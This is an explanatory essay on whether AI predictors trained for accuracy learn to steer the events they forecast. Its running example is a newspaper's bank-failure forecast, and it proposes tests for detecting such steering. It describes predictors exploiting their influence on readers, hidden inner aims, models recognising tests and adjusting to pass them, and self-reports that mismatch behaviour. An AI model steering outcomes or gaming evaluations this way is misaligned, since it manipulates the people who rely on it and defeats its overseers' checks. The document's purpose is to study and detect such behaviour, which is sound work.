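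A system can also influence something that the predictor inside it has no incentive to influence. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common form of reinforcement learning in which a *critic* forecasts the reward for each action and an *actor* takes the action with the highest forecast. A diagram that shows the critic as the only decision-maker contains no incentive to influence the reward, although the two parts together work to increase it. Jørgensen and colleagues give a mathematical account of when such a pair counts as a single agent. The chess classifier and the rule for playing its highest-rated move form a similar pair, and so would the newspaper's predictor and a scaffold that always printed the number with the lowest chance of failure.

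## Whether training for accuracy yields a predictor that ignores effects

Even if the newspaper's training set-up gives a predictor nothing to gain by influencing depositors, the trained predictor might still choose its answers in order to influence them. The argument that it will not do so has four premises:

1. The loss compares the predictor's answers only with fixed records.
2. None of those records depends on the predictor's own answers.
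3. Nobody selects among predictors, at any other step, by what their answers bring about.
4. Training gives a predictor only the tendencies it selects for.

If all of these assumptions are true, a predictor trained for accuracy will not steer the events it forecasts. Bengio and colleagues require their design to meet the conditions on the loss, the records and the selection of predictors. They defend a weaker version of the claim about tendencies, that a dangerous tendency is very unlikely to appear if training does not select for it.

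Most chat assistants don't meet these conditions. Developers first train a language model to predict a fixed body of text, which fits the argument, but they then usually tune it on people's ratings of its answers. A rating is an effect that an answer has on a reader. An assistant that forecasts the bank's failure has therefore learned from its answers' effects on raters, though not on depositors.

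### Records that earlier forecasts shaped

When the newspaper retrains its predictor on banks whose depositors read last year's forecasts, the records depend on its earlier forecasts. This dependence can do harm, as it did to the lender's applicants, but it does not necessarily reward steering. If the training procedure treats each recorded outcome as a constant, repeated retraining leads to the correct forecast of 0.146 rather than the best-scoring forecast of 0.032. Bengio and colleagues allow this kind of retraining.

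If the predictor instead uses the log of past forecasts to learn how well each printed number tends to score, it will choose 0.032. It has then learned to exploit the depositors, even though the records were fixed before training began.

### Selection outside the loss

An incentive to steer can also come from a second procedure that selects among learners. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this with small artificial problems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *hidden* if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner would not learn it even with unlimited practice. Changing the learning algorithm can *reveal* the incentive, even if the loss stays the same.

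In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for each is zero, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. This bad prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now but makes the next round easier. Ordinary gradient training passed the test because each adjustment was based only on the current round's loss, so the easier next round did not reinforce the bad prediction.

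Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier rounds, so it scored better and was more likely to be copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up making the bad prediction because selection had favoured it for its effect. Replacing learners more often also made this more likely.

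A second test showed that a learner can exploit its influence without any outer selection. In each round the learner either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The learner is supposed to maximize only the current round's score, so it should defect. But one standard algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and because it usually repeats its last action, most of its records of cooperating come from rounds that followed cooperation. Those rounds had higher scores, so cooperating looked about as good as defecting. The newspaper's log of past scores could mislead a predictor in a similar way.

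Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes the next round easier then benefits whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% of actions with ten learners and a replacement after every step.

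The remedy failed in a third, larger experiment, which simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the incentive. These experiments date from 2020, and the learner in the number-guessing test adjusted only two numbers, so the results show that the mechanism exists but not how often it operates in large models.

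Context swapping would not have helped the newspaper much. If twenty newspapers in twenty towns swapped predictors every month, no predictor could improve its own score by making next month's banks easier to forecast. But printing 0.032 instead of 0.146 improves the predictor's score on this month's bank, before the swap.

Choosing among saved versions of a predictor by their live scores is a milder form of the same selection. Suppose one version prints 0.10 for banks like this one and another prints the correct 0.146. Their expected Brier scores are 0.108 and 0.125, so choosing by live scores favours the inaccurate version. The gap is small relative to luck, and the newspaper would need about 1,800 banks per version before it exceeded two standard errors. A local newspaper might never collect that many cases, but a company that answers thousands of questions a day could do so within a week.

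### How forecasting models learn from outcomes

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to forecast by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward is usually based on the Brier score. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw each question once, in date order, with headlines from before the forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven samples from the best model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices.

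The outcomes were already settled, so the forecasts could not affect them, and the model's bets were hypothetical. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also used resolved Polymarket questions (about 2,100), but had the model search the web for its own evidence during training. Filters hid anything published after each question's cutoff date. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends this approach to agents that revisit an event on several dates, and uses the final outcome to train the decisions made on every date.

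In such training, the only thing that prevents the model from learning to steer outcomes is that they happened before it made its forecasts. If the same algorithm were trained on live forecasts that people read, it could learn to prefer 0.032 for the bank.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model on live forecasts. Every day the system collects questions from 72 websites and keeps about 500. At 20:00 the model searches the web and forecasts events due to be settled the next day. At 20:30 the next day the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and uses them to update the model. One sample question is whether Dallas will reach a high of 84–85°F.

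This loop works whether or not anyone reads the forecasts. If the operators keep them private, the model resembles a counterfactual oracle whose answers are always hidden during training. If they publish them, whether a forecast can affect the outcome depends on the question. A forecast cannot change the temperature in Dallas. But one question Turtel and colleagues used was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press conference that day, and a speaker who had seen a prominent forecast could easily make it right or wrong. *Future-as-Label* (2026), another proposal for learning from real outcomes, likewise evaluates predictions after events have settled, but the delay alone does not show whether a prediction influenced the event.

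The training algorithm also matters. Turtel and colleagues tried GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to the same question and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which can remove the incentive for accurate probabilities that a strictly proper scoring rule provides, even when nobody reads the forecast.

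Suppose an event has probability 0.1 and the model samples the answers 0 and 0.1. The answer 0.1 has the better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.09 against 0.10. But nine times out of ten the event does not happen, and the answer 0 scores slightly better. Dividing by the spread gives each of these small advantages the same weight as the large disadvantage when the event does happen, so training pushes the model toward 0. Without safeguards, 39.3% of this model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When Turtel and colleagues stopped dividing by the spread, the share fell to 7.9%.

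Comparing answers within a group could, however, reduce the incentive to steer. Suppose the newspaper's predictor samples two forecasts, 0.10 and 0.146, and the newspaper prints one at random but scores both on what then happens to the bank. Printing 0.10 makes the bank's survival more predictable, but this affects both scores, so the advantage cancels out when they are compared, as it does in zero-sum competition. Averaged over which forecast is printed, 0.146 scores better because it is closer to the truth. If each forecast were scored only on what happened when it was printed, 0.10 would score better.

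Turtel and colleagues got their most accurate model from ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. Because that estimate does not depend on what happens to the bank, subtracting it would not cancel the benefit of steering. This contrast comes from the algebra, not from an experiment. Group comparison also gives only partial protection, because a printed forecast that causes a panic can still beat a calmer one, as with two competing predictors.

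### What old records leave open

Suppose the newspaper avoids all these problems by training only on old records of banks that nobody had read a forecast about, and by never selecting a predictor by live results. Hudson and Treutlein point out that such records contain no examples of a prediction affecting its outcome. Several rules would fit the records equally well, so the records do not settle how the predictor will behave once it has influence.

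| Rule the predictor might learn | Answer when nobody will read it | Answer for the newspaper to print |
|---|---|---|
| Give the chance of failure if nobody reads the forecast | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Give a forecast that is still correct once printed | 0.30 | 0.146, 0.5 or 0.854 |
| Give the forecast with the best expected score | 0.30 | 0.032 or 0.968 |
| Be accurate until an answer could ruin a bank | 0.30 | 0.854 |

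The training loss is the same for all four rules, so something other than the loss must determine which one the predictor learns. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that it might be simplicity. A predictor that truthfully reports its estimates only has to calculate the probabilities, while one that maximises its score must also work out which report would score best. On the old records this extra step gains nothing, because a strictly proper scoring rule already makes the truthful report the best one.

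This is a reason to expect truthful reporting rather than score-maximising, but it does not determine which world the predictor describes or which self-consistent forecast it picks. It also assumes that the extra calculation is hard to learn. A language model trained on a lot of text about people pursuing goals, and about scoring rules, may already contain most of what the calculation requires. Hudson and Treutlein think an oracle with the strongest property, ignoring every effect of its answers, is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training process that would make it more likely. They are more hopeful that training will produce a predictor that treats each question in isolation, but say that current methods can neither guarantee nor check this.

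LawZero plans to train on toy cases in which forecasts affect outcomes, which would narrow the range of predictors that training could produce. A predictor that always answered as if nobody would read its forecast would do badly on questions about what happens if the newspaper prints a certain number. But a predictor could pass all the toy cases and still behave differently with real depositors.

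The rule in the last row of the table is an example of a learned internal goal. Researchers worry that a network might develop an *inner optimiser*, a process that searches for answers that serve some aim of its own. Training can leave such an aim in place if it doesn't affect the loss, so the premise that a predictor has only the tendencies that training selects for is too strong.

### Planning within a text

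Language models trained largely to predict text can choose words for their effect on later text. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhyming couplets. Before it began the second line of one couplet, the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

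This result is evidence against the idea that a system which outputs one word at a time cannot aim at anything further ahead. It is consistent with the premise about tendencies, because text prediction selects for this kind of planning. Human poets choose their rhymes in advance, so a model predicts a poem better if it works out the likely rhyme early. The experiment also can't show what training for accuracy alone produces, because Anthropic had trained the model further after it learned to predict text.

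The rhyme is part of the text the model is writing, whereas a bank failure happens in the world after people have read the text. Planning a rhyme therefore suggests that a predictor could have some of the machinery for choosing words for their effects on readers, but it does not show that the model chooses words this way. Forecasting models often write out their reasoning before they give a number, and reinforcement learning rewards the whole text based on the forecast's score. This selects for reasoning that leads to good scores. Whether it also selects for influencing events depends on whether the forecasts affect the outcomes used in training.

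### How rare dangerous predictors might be

Bengio and colleagues accept that training could produce a predictor with a hidden aim, but they argue that this is extremely unlikely. They call a predictor *dangerous* if using it, with the scaffold's harm check in place, raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never giving an answer. Their main theorem says that at every step of training,

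probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell describes how rare dangerous predictors are before training. If we sort all the predictors that random initial parameters could produce into narrow bands of nearly equal loss, some fraction of each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training is meant to make predictors more accurate, so we sort by loss to let the theorem compare trained predictors with random ones that are equally accurate.

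C_bad limits how much more common training can make the dangerous predictors within a band. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous at the start, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting one is at most one in a billion. If training could make them a trillion times more common, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

Within each band, the dangerous fraction is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that figure. The difficult part of the argument is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

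#### The case for a small R_shell

Bengio and colleagues illustrate R_shell with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for harm. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, they suppose, the predictor would have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

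0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They say that the figure of one in a hundred is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, but the calculation depends heavily on independence. A neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so one flaw can cause many errors. Suppose one predictor in a million has a flaw that makes it underestimate every slow-acting psychological harm. That predictor might approve all 10,000 replies, and R_shell would then be at least one in a million in that band.

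An appendix to the paper replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric argument, which treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each question. If the direction is uniformly random, the errors are unlikely to concentrate on the few questions that matter for a particular harm. For example, if 10,000 of a million dimensions concern the harm, they account for 1% of the total squared error on average. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they account for at least 2% is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. But real networks do not make errors in uniformly random directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage could disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that barely change the loss and that many predictors share.

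LawZero does not plan to start from an existing language model, so R_shell refers to networks with random parameters. The forecasting models of Turtel and colleagues and of Afifi and colleagues started from language models already trained on human writing. Dangerous tendencies may be much more common among such models than among random networks, so estimates of R_shell for LawZero's design do not apply to those forecasting models.

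#### The case for a small C_bad

The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in the training refers to the harm. Training can still favour some equally accurate predictors over others, for instance because their parameters are easier to reach. But it would favour the dangerous ones only if whatever made their parameters easier to reach happened to correlate with danger.

However, the correlation might not be an accident. A predictor with an aim of its own could try to be accurate so that people would release it. If that aim made it learn faster, training would favour it for its accuracy, without rewarding its effects. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever its origin, a dangerous predictor must misjudge harm across many questions, and that their loss penalises those errors. In their design, the loss is zero only if every answer, including those about the future, matches the Bayesian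 posterior. This would rule out a predictor that is accurate about old banks but lies about new ones. But a real training run can check only a finite sample of questions, and their guarantee does not include corrections for finite data and computing power.

#### What the theorem establishes

The safety case combines mathematical results with claims that Bengio and colleagues support only by informal argument.

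| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| If training multiplies the dangerous fraction of every band by at most C_bad, the bound holds | Proved |
| Uniformly random errors rarely concentrate on one harm | Proved |
| R_shell is tiny for realistic harms | Conjectured |
| C_bad is small if training ignores effects | Conjectured |
| With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
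| The posterior itself, with the harm check, stays within the harm limit | Assumed; needs checking for each use |

Neither R_shell nor C_bad can be calculated directly in practice. Sampling random parameters would not help much with R_shell, because a random network is almost never as accurate as a trained one, so the bands that matter most would contain almost no samples.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that doesn't use C_bad, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If the predictor approaches the posterior, and the posterior is safe to use with the harm check, then the predictor becomes safe in the limit. This doesn't show that a predictor is safe if its training stops earlier, as all real training does.

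The theorem is also meant for harms that require many coordinated errors, but a single printed number can ruin the bank. The predictor might need to make only two errors, one that leads the scaffold to consider 0.854 and one that makes the harm check approve it. At the same illustrative error rate of one in a hundred, and again assuming the errors are independent, one predictor in 10,000 would make both.

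## How to test a trained predictor

Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad in practice, so a newspaper can't use the theorem from Bengio and colleagues to determine whether its predictor chooses answers for their effects. The newspaper has to test the predictor instead.

Asking the predictor how it chooses its answers is unlikely to help. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what language models report about their own behaviour with what they do on nine measures, including flattering users and exploiting flaws in a scoring system. The correlation between report and behaviour averaged 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour much better, with a correlation of 0.53.

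A tester can learn more by testing the predictor on invented banks. She describes a bank and its depositors to the predictor and prints its answer in a simulated newspaper. She then decides at random whether the bank fails, using a response function that gives the probability of failure for each printed answer. Because she wrote the function, she knows which answers are correct and which would get the best score.

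### What each answer would show

Suppose the tester describes the bank from the earlier sections and tells the predictor that the newspaper will print its answer.

| Printed answer | Chance of failure once printed | Predictor it fits | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.273 | Gives the unread answer | It did not believe that people would read the answer, or could not work out how they would react |
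| 0.146 | 0.146 | Gives a self-consistent prediction | It favours banks that survive |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Gives a self-consistent prediction | It has no idea and is guessing |
| 0.854 | 0.854 | Gives a self-consistent prediction | It favours banks that fail |
| 0.032 | 0.102 | Maximises its expected score | It is too optimistic about banks |
| 0.968 | 0.898 | Maximises its expected score | It is too pessimistic about banks |

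An answer of 0.30 is evidence that the predictor isn't maximising its score on this question, but it may have given that answer because it couldn't work out what depositors would do. The tester can check by asking how likely the bank is to fail if the newspaper prints 0.8. A predictor that answers 0.82 can work out how depositors would react, so its 0.30 is more likely to be a deliberate forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

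The answers 0.146 and 0.854 are both correct, so a single answer can't show why the predictor chose one over the other.

An answer of 0.032 is more informative, because its error is the size that score-maximising would produce. A second bank can help rule out optimism as the explanation. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* describes a bank where a forecast of p makes the chance of a run p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The correct forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but a forecast of 1 has the best expected Brier score, even though the chance of a run is then 0.946. An optimistic predictor would give a low number for both banks, whereas a score-maximising one would forecast 1 for the second.

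### Telling the predictor whether people will read its answer

The tester can ask about the same bank twice, in separate conversations, changing only one sentence. In one version, the newspaper will print the answer tomorrow, and in the other, nobody will see it until the month is over. The tester then measures the difference between the two answers.

Researchers already use this method to find out what drives a language model's answers. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains, they plant a cue in a question, such as a suggested answer, and then remove it. If the model's answer changes, the cue mattered. The paper also reports that two models became much better at judging whether removing a cue would change their answer after they were trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. A predictor trained this way might be able to report whether readers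 affect its answers, but someone would still have to check those reports by changing the question.

For the bank, the difference is zero if the predictor always gives the unread answer, 15 percentage points if it moves from 0.30 to 0.146, and 27 points if it moves from 0.30 to 0.032. The correct answer changes when people read it, so a difference is not in itself a fault. To tell the last two predictors apart, the tester can change the depositors' reactions without changing the correct forecasts, as in the earlier experiment.

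Language models often give different answers to the same question. If the answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 30 answers to each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is small enough to distinguish these three cases.

The extra sentence can also carry information about the bank. Newspapers write about banks in trouble, so a predictor might raise its estimate just because a newspaper is interested. The tester can avoid this by saying that a coin toss decided whether to print the answer. She should also include questions that readers can't affect, such as the return of a comet. If those answers change too, the predictor is responding to the wording.

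A predictor might also assign a low probability to its answer staying hidden, because users may ask the same question again in other words. It would then give similar answers in both versions of the test, and the tester would wrongly conclude that its answers don't depend on whether anyone reads them.

In the closest recent experiment, *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) told language models about feedback between forecasts and events in general, but not about the effects of their own forecasts. Park asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro whether the American stock market would rise or fall the next month. The questions covered 144 months from the dot-com bubble and the global financial crisis, with dates and price levels disguised. Some prompts gave only prices, while the fullest also gave company earnings and explained George Soros's theory that investors' beliefs change the conditions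 they are trying to judge.

| Model | Months of history shown | Correct with prices only | Correct with the full theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 54.9% | 59.0% |

With 144 months, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so most of the differences between models could easily be chance, though Park argues that the variation is not noise. The markets had moved long before the models made their forecasts, so no forecast could affect its outcome. Park leaves to future work the case where the prompt describes the forecaster as a participant.

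Little other work exists. There seems to be no published study in which researchers told a language model that its own forecast would influence an event, then compared its answers with the self-consistent and score-maximising forecasts.

### Comparing printed forecasts with what happened

In the second test, the tester prints forecasts about many invented banks and lets the simulated depositors react. She groups similar forecasts and compares the average forecast in each group with the share of banks in that group that failed.

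If the predictor prints 0.032, the gap is seven percentage points, and a test with about 100 banks has an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If it prints the unread answer of 0.30, that figure is only 2.7 points too high, and the same chance of detection takes about 2,200 banks.

Without grouping, the errors could cancel out. A predictor that gave 0.032 for half the banks and 0.968 for the rest would average 0.5, and half the banks would fail. The average forecast would match the overall failure rate even though every forecast was wrong by seven percentage points.

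Overconfidence and steering can both produce forecasts that are too close to 0 or 1. To tell them apart, the tester can repeat the comparison with forecasts that nobody reads. Overconfidence should appear in both sets, while errors due to steering should appear only when people read the forecasts. A predictor that doesn't know how depositors react to forecasts will also go wrong only on the ones they read, so the tester should check separately whether it knows this.

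Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, made a related comparison with small neural networks. The networks forecast which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight possible actions, given eight facts about the situation. A simulated decision maker used the forecasts to choose an action. Hudson deliberately let the networks learn to exploit their forecasts' influence on that choice. The networks became steadily more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. They had learned to steer the decision maker toward predictable actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving.

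Hudson then tried the zero-sum competition described earlier, in which forecasts compete on accuracy. This prevented networks from learning to steer, and reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. Competition between two different forecasts from the same network worked faster and more completely than just stopping training from exploiting the decision maker's choice.

Hudson's experiment shows that a tester can detect steering by checking forecasts about actions that nobody took. This check works only in a simulation, where the tester knows what every action would have led to. Hudson also deliberately built the incentive to steer into training, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce steering.

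Outside a simulation, the tester also doesn't know how readers react. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which examines whether prediction market prices influence events, calls the size of such effects an open empirical question. Their direction can also vary. A forecast that a candidate is sure to win might keep the candidate's supporters at home or discourage the other side's voters. A newspaper that finds no gap therefore can't tell whether its predictor correctly accounts for readers' reactions or whether readers ignored the forecasts. It would have to withhold some forecasts at random to find out.

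### Offering several correct answers

The third test checks whether a predictor favors one kind of self-consistent answer, such as answers that lead to failure. An answer is self-consistent if it would prove correct once the predictor gave it, and Heitzig calls choosing among such answers "an act". The tester writes many questions that each have two self-consistent answers and counts how often the predictor picks the kind being tested. Comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot reveal this preference, because either answer would be correct.

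The test can also use subjects other than banks. Hudson and Treutlein point to real prediction markets on whether a named person would find a research partner or a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable, while a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either forecast could be self-fulfilling.

Suppose that a predictor without a preference would pick each kind of answer half the time, and that the tester wants to detect a preference of 70:30. The number of independent questions she needs is

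n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47.

The value 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at about 5%, and 0.84 gives about an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. With 47 questions, she would report a preference if the predictor picked one kind of answer at least 31 times. Detecting weaker preferences takes more questions, 194 for a 60:40 split and about 780 for 55:45.

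The questions have to be independent, so asking about one bank in 47 ways would not be enough. A 2022 experiment by Murphy and Megan shows the difficulty. They tested InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They told each model to choose at random between two statements labelled A and B, one abusive and one friendly, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two letters.

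Three of the four InstructGPT models favoured the letter of the friendly statement, while the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. The experiment used 1,088 test prompts, plus 1,122 control prompts in which both statements were abusive or both were friendly. But Murphy and Megan warn that the prompts combined only about 32 sets of statements with about 25 templates, so their error bars were probably too narrow. If answers to prompts with the same statements had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,088 prompts would be only as informative as about 62 independent ones.

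The researchers first took the models' preference between lettered options as a sign that the models were looking ahead to the text they would have to write after choosing a letter. They later realised that a model might avoid the letter A just because it stood next to abusive text. To separate the two explanations, they planned to compare prompts where the model would naturally repeat the whole statement with prompts where a letter would be enough. A stronger preference in the first group would suggest that the model was looking ahead. Even then, the result would show only that the model chose words for their effect on later text, not for their effect on the world.

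A predictor can also pick the same kind of answer every time without preferring the outcome. As Treutlein and Hudson note, its choice may depend only on where it starts and how it searches. If all 47 banks have an unread answer of 0.30, a predictor that starts there and corrects itself will print 0.146 every time. This would look like a strong preference for survival, even though the predictor only followed the same procedure for each bank.

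The tester can reduce this problem by giving half the banks an unread answer of 0.70. The same procedure then leads to 0.146 for one half and 0.854 for the other, while a predictor that chose its answers to help banks survive would still favour 0.146 for both. She should also vary the order of the information, and ask half the time for the chance that the bank survives, in case the predictor favours small numbers.

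Some predictors may not be able to find a self-consistent answer. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) tested four open language models on puzzles in which statements refer to one another's truth in a circle. Each puzzle had exactly one consistent solution, but a model could not find it by following the references from statement to statement. The models wrongly called these puzzles inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than matching puzzles that had the same answer but no circle.

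The models did better on self-referring puzzles that they could settle in a few steps, so self-reference alone was not the difficulty. A forecast that depends on its own effects has the same circular structure as the harder puzzles. A predictor that cannot work out such a forecast might instead give the one that would be correct if nobody read it, and a tester could mistake this for indifference to the forecast's effects. The tester can make the task easier by listing the self-consistent forecasts and asking the predictor to choose one, but the list makes it more obvious that the question is a test.

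### Swapping the labels

The fourth test applies the idea behind consequence invariance, which is that relabelling equally likely futures should not change the answers. Bengio and colleagues include swapping self-consistent forecasts that have the same prior probability as one of these relabellings.

The tester could invent a town with two banks, Alder and Birch, that have identical loans and depositors. Exactly one will suffer a run this month, and each is equally likely to if nobody publishes a forecast. The newspaper prints the chance that the run will hit Alder, and depositors react along the same S-shaped curve as before, so 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854 would each be correct if printed. The tester then swaps the two names throughout the question, so that it asks for the chance that the run will hit Birch.

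An invariant predictor gives the same number in both versions, so if it gave Alder 0.146 in the first, it should give Birch 0.146 in the second. A predictor whose outputs were chosen to make Alder fail would give Alder 0.854 and then Birch 0.146, a difference of 71 percentage points.

A smaller difference may come from an accidental association. For example, "Alder" may resemble the name of a bank that failed, or the training text may mention one name more often. The tester can draw many pairs of names at random after training has finished, so that these associations average out. She can also repeat the test with forecasts that nobody will read. If the difference appears only when people will read the answer, an accidental association is less likely to explain it.

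Swapping labels misses any preference that treats both banks alike. A predictor that chose its output to make the outcome predictable could give 0.146 or 0.854 instead of 0.5, and would pass as long as it gave the same number after the swap. A predictor that always directed the run at whichever bank the question named first would also pass.

The test also needs two identical banks, which the tester can invent but a newspaper will rarely find.

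### Why passing is weak evidence

A predictor could pass all four tests because it recognises them as tests. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A question about an invented bank, with a complete description of how depositors react, is easy to recognise as a test. A question about a real bank is more convincing, but the tester doesn't know how its depositors would react and so can't say which answers are correct.

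A preference is much harder to find if the predictor recognises even some of the test questions. Suppose a predictor has a 70:30 preference but recognises half of the questions and splits its answers to those evenly. The preference then looks like 60:40, and the tester needs 194 questions instead of 47.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, proposes giving a language model the game that Krueger and colleagues used in 2020, in which cooperating lowers the current reward and raises the next one. The test would check whether the model sacrifices reward now to improve its later situation, but the post reports no results. One difficulty is that the original game tested learning algorithms, which receive rewards, whereas a trained language model must be given its objective in some other way.

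The tester could explain the goal in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. According to the post, it is more straightforward to train the model further on the game, rewarding only the current round, and if the model still cooperated, that would be fairly strong evidence that it is dangerous. But the original paper may have been in the model's training data, and the game is simple enough for a moderately capable model to recognise.

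A language model could also fail a test because it is imitating one of the many characters in its training text who plan ahead. A commenter on the post called this a central obstacle, because nobody has a reliable way to separate a model's own tendencies from those of a character it is imitating. The post's author suggested testing the model in situations unlike anything in the training text, perhaps described in an invented language.

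A preference that appears only when the stakes are high is even harder to find. If it affects one question in a thousand, a test with 47 questions has less than a 5% chance of including one of them. The tester would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance, and one odd answer would not reveal a pattern. She could write only high-stakes questions, but she doesn't know which stakes trigger the preference, and dramatic questions may be the easiest to recognise as tests.

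### Testing many predictors at once

Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to test their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting parameters and sort them into narrow bands of similar loss. They would then search each band for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where training most often ends up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is tiny. The paper reports no results from this test.

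A search that finds no dangerous predictors proves much less. If researchers examine 300 randomly sampled predictors from a band and correctly find that none is dangerous, the true share of dangerous predictors in the band could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the share is below one in a trillion, they would need to examine about three trillion predictors. The search can also miss a dangerous predictor, for the same reasons that a single predictor can pass the four tests. Bengio and colleagues therefore say experiments can refute the claim but cannot certify it without further arguments about the structure of such predictors' errors.

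Testing trained predictors also can't show which part of the bound is wrong. If five out of 300 are dangerous, dangerous predictors may have been common among untrained networks with the same loss, or training may have favoured them. To find out which, researchers would have to examine accurate networks that training has not selected, but choosing parameters at random almost never produces one.

Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level. Researchers could also explore many networks with similar loss using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds random noise to keep the parameters from settling on fixed values. These methods might work for small networks, but the results might not hold for large ones.

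### Looking inside the predictor

Examining a predictor's internals could help resolve some of the ambiguous results. Murphy and Megan concluded that they would need to analyse their models' internals to tell whether the models looked ahead or just avoided a letter next to abusive text.

Bae used unrelated arithmetic problems to find patterns in each model's internal activity that indicated whether a statement was true. After a model read a non-circular puzzle, these patterns revealed the correct answer. They did not do so for the circular puzzles, which suggests that the models had not worked out the answer by then, though they might have stored it in some other form. When a predictor gives the unread answer, a tester could use a similar method to check whether it has worked out the self-consistent forecast but not reported it.

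The tester could also look for a pattern inside the predictor that indicates whether it classifies a question as a test. If she found one, she could discard the questions classified as tests, or suppress the pattern and see whether the answers changed. If she didn't find one, the predictor might still be distinguishing tests from other questions, because she might have looked in the wrong place.

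A tester could suppress the predictor's representation of what happens *after* the bank fails, such as who buys its branches, as Anthropic's researchers suppressed a planned rhyme. The chance of failure doesn't depend on who buys the branches, so if the forecast moved from 0.854 to 0.146, the tester would have reason to suspect that the predictor had chosen the forecast for its consequences. This test would be more revealing than finding that the predictor represents a panic among depositors, which wouldn't show that anything was wrong, since an accurate forecaster has to represent the panic too.
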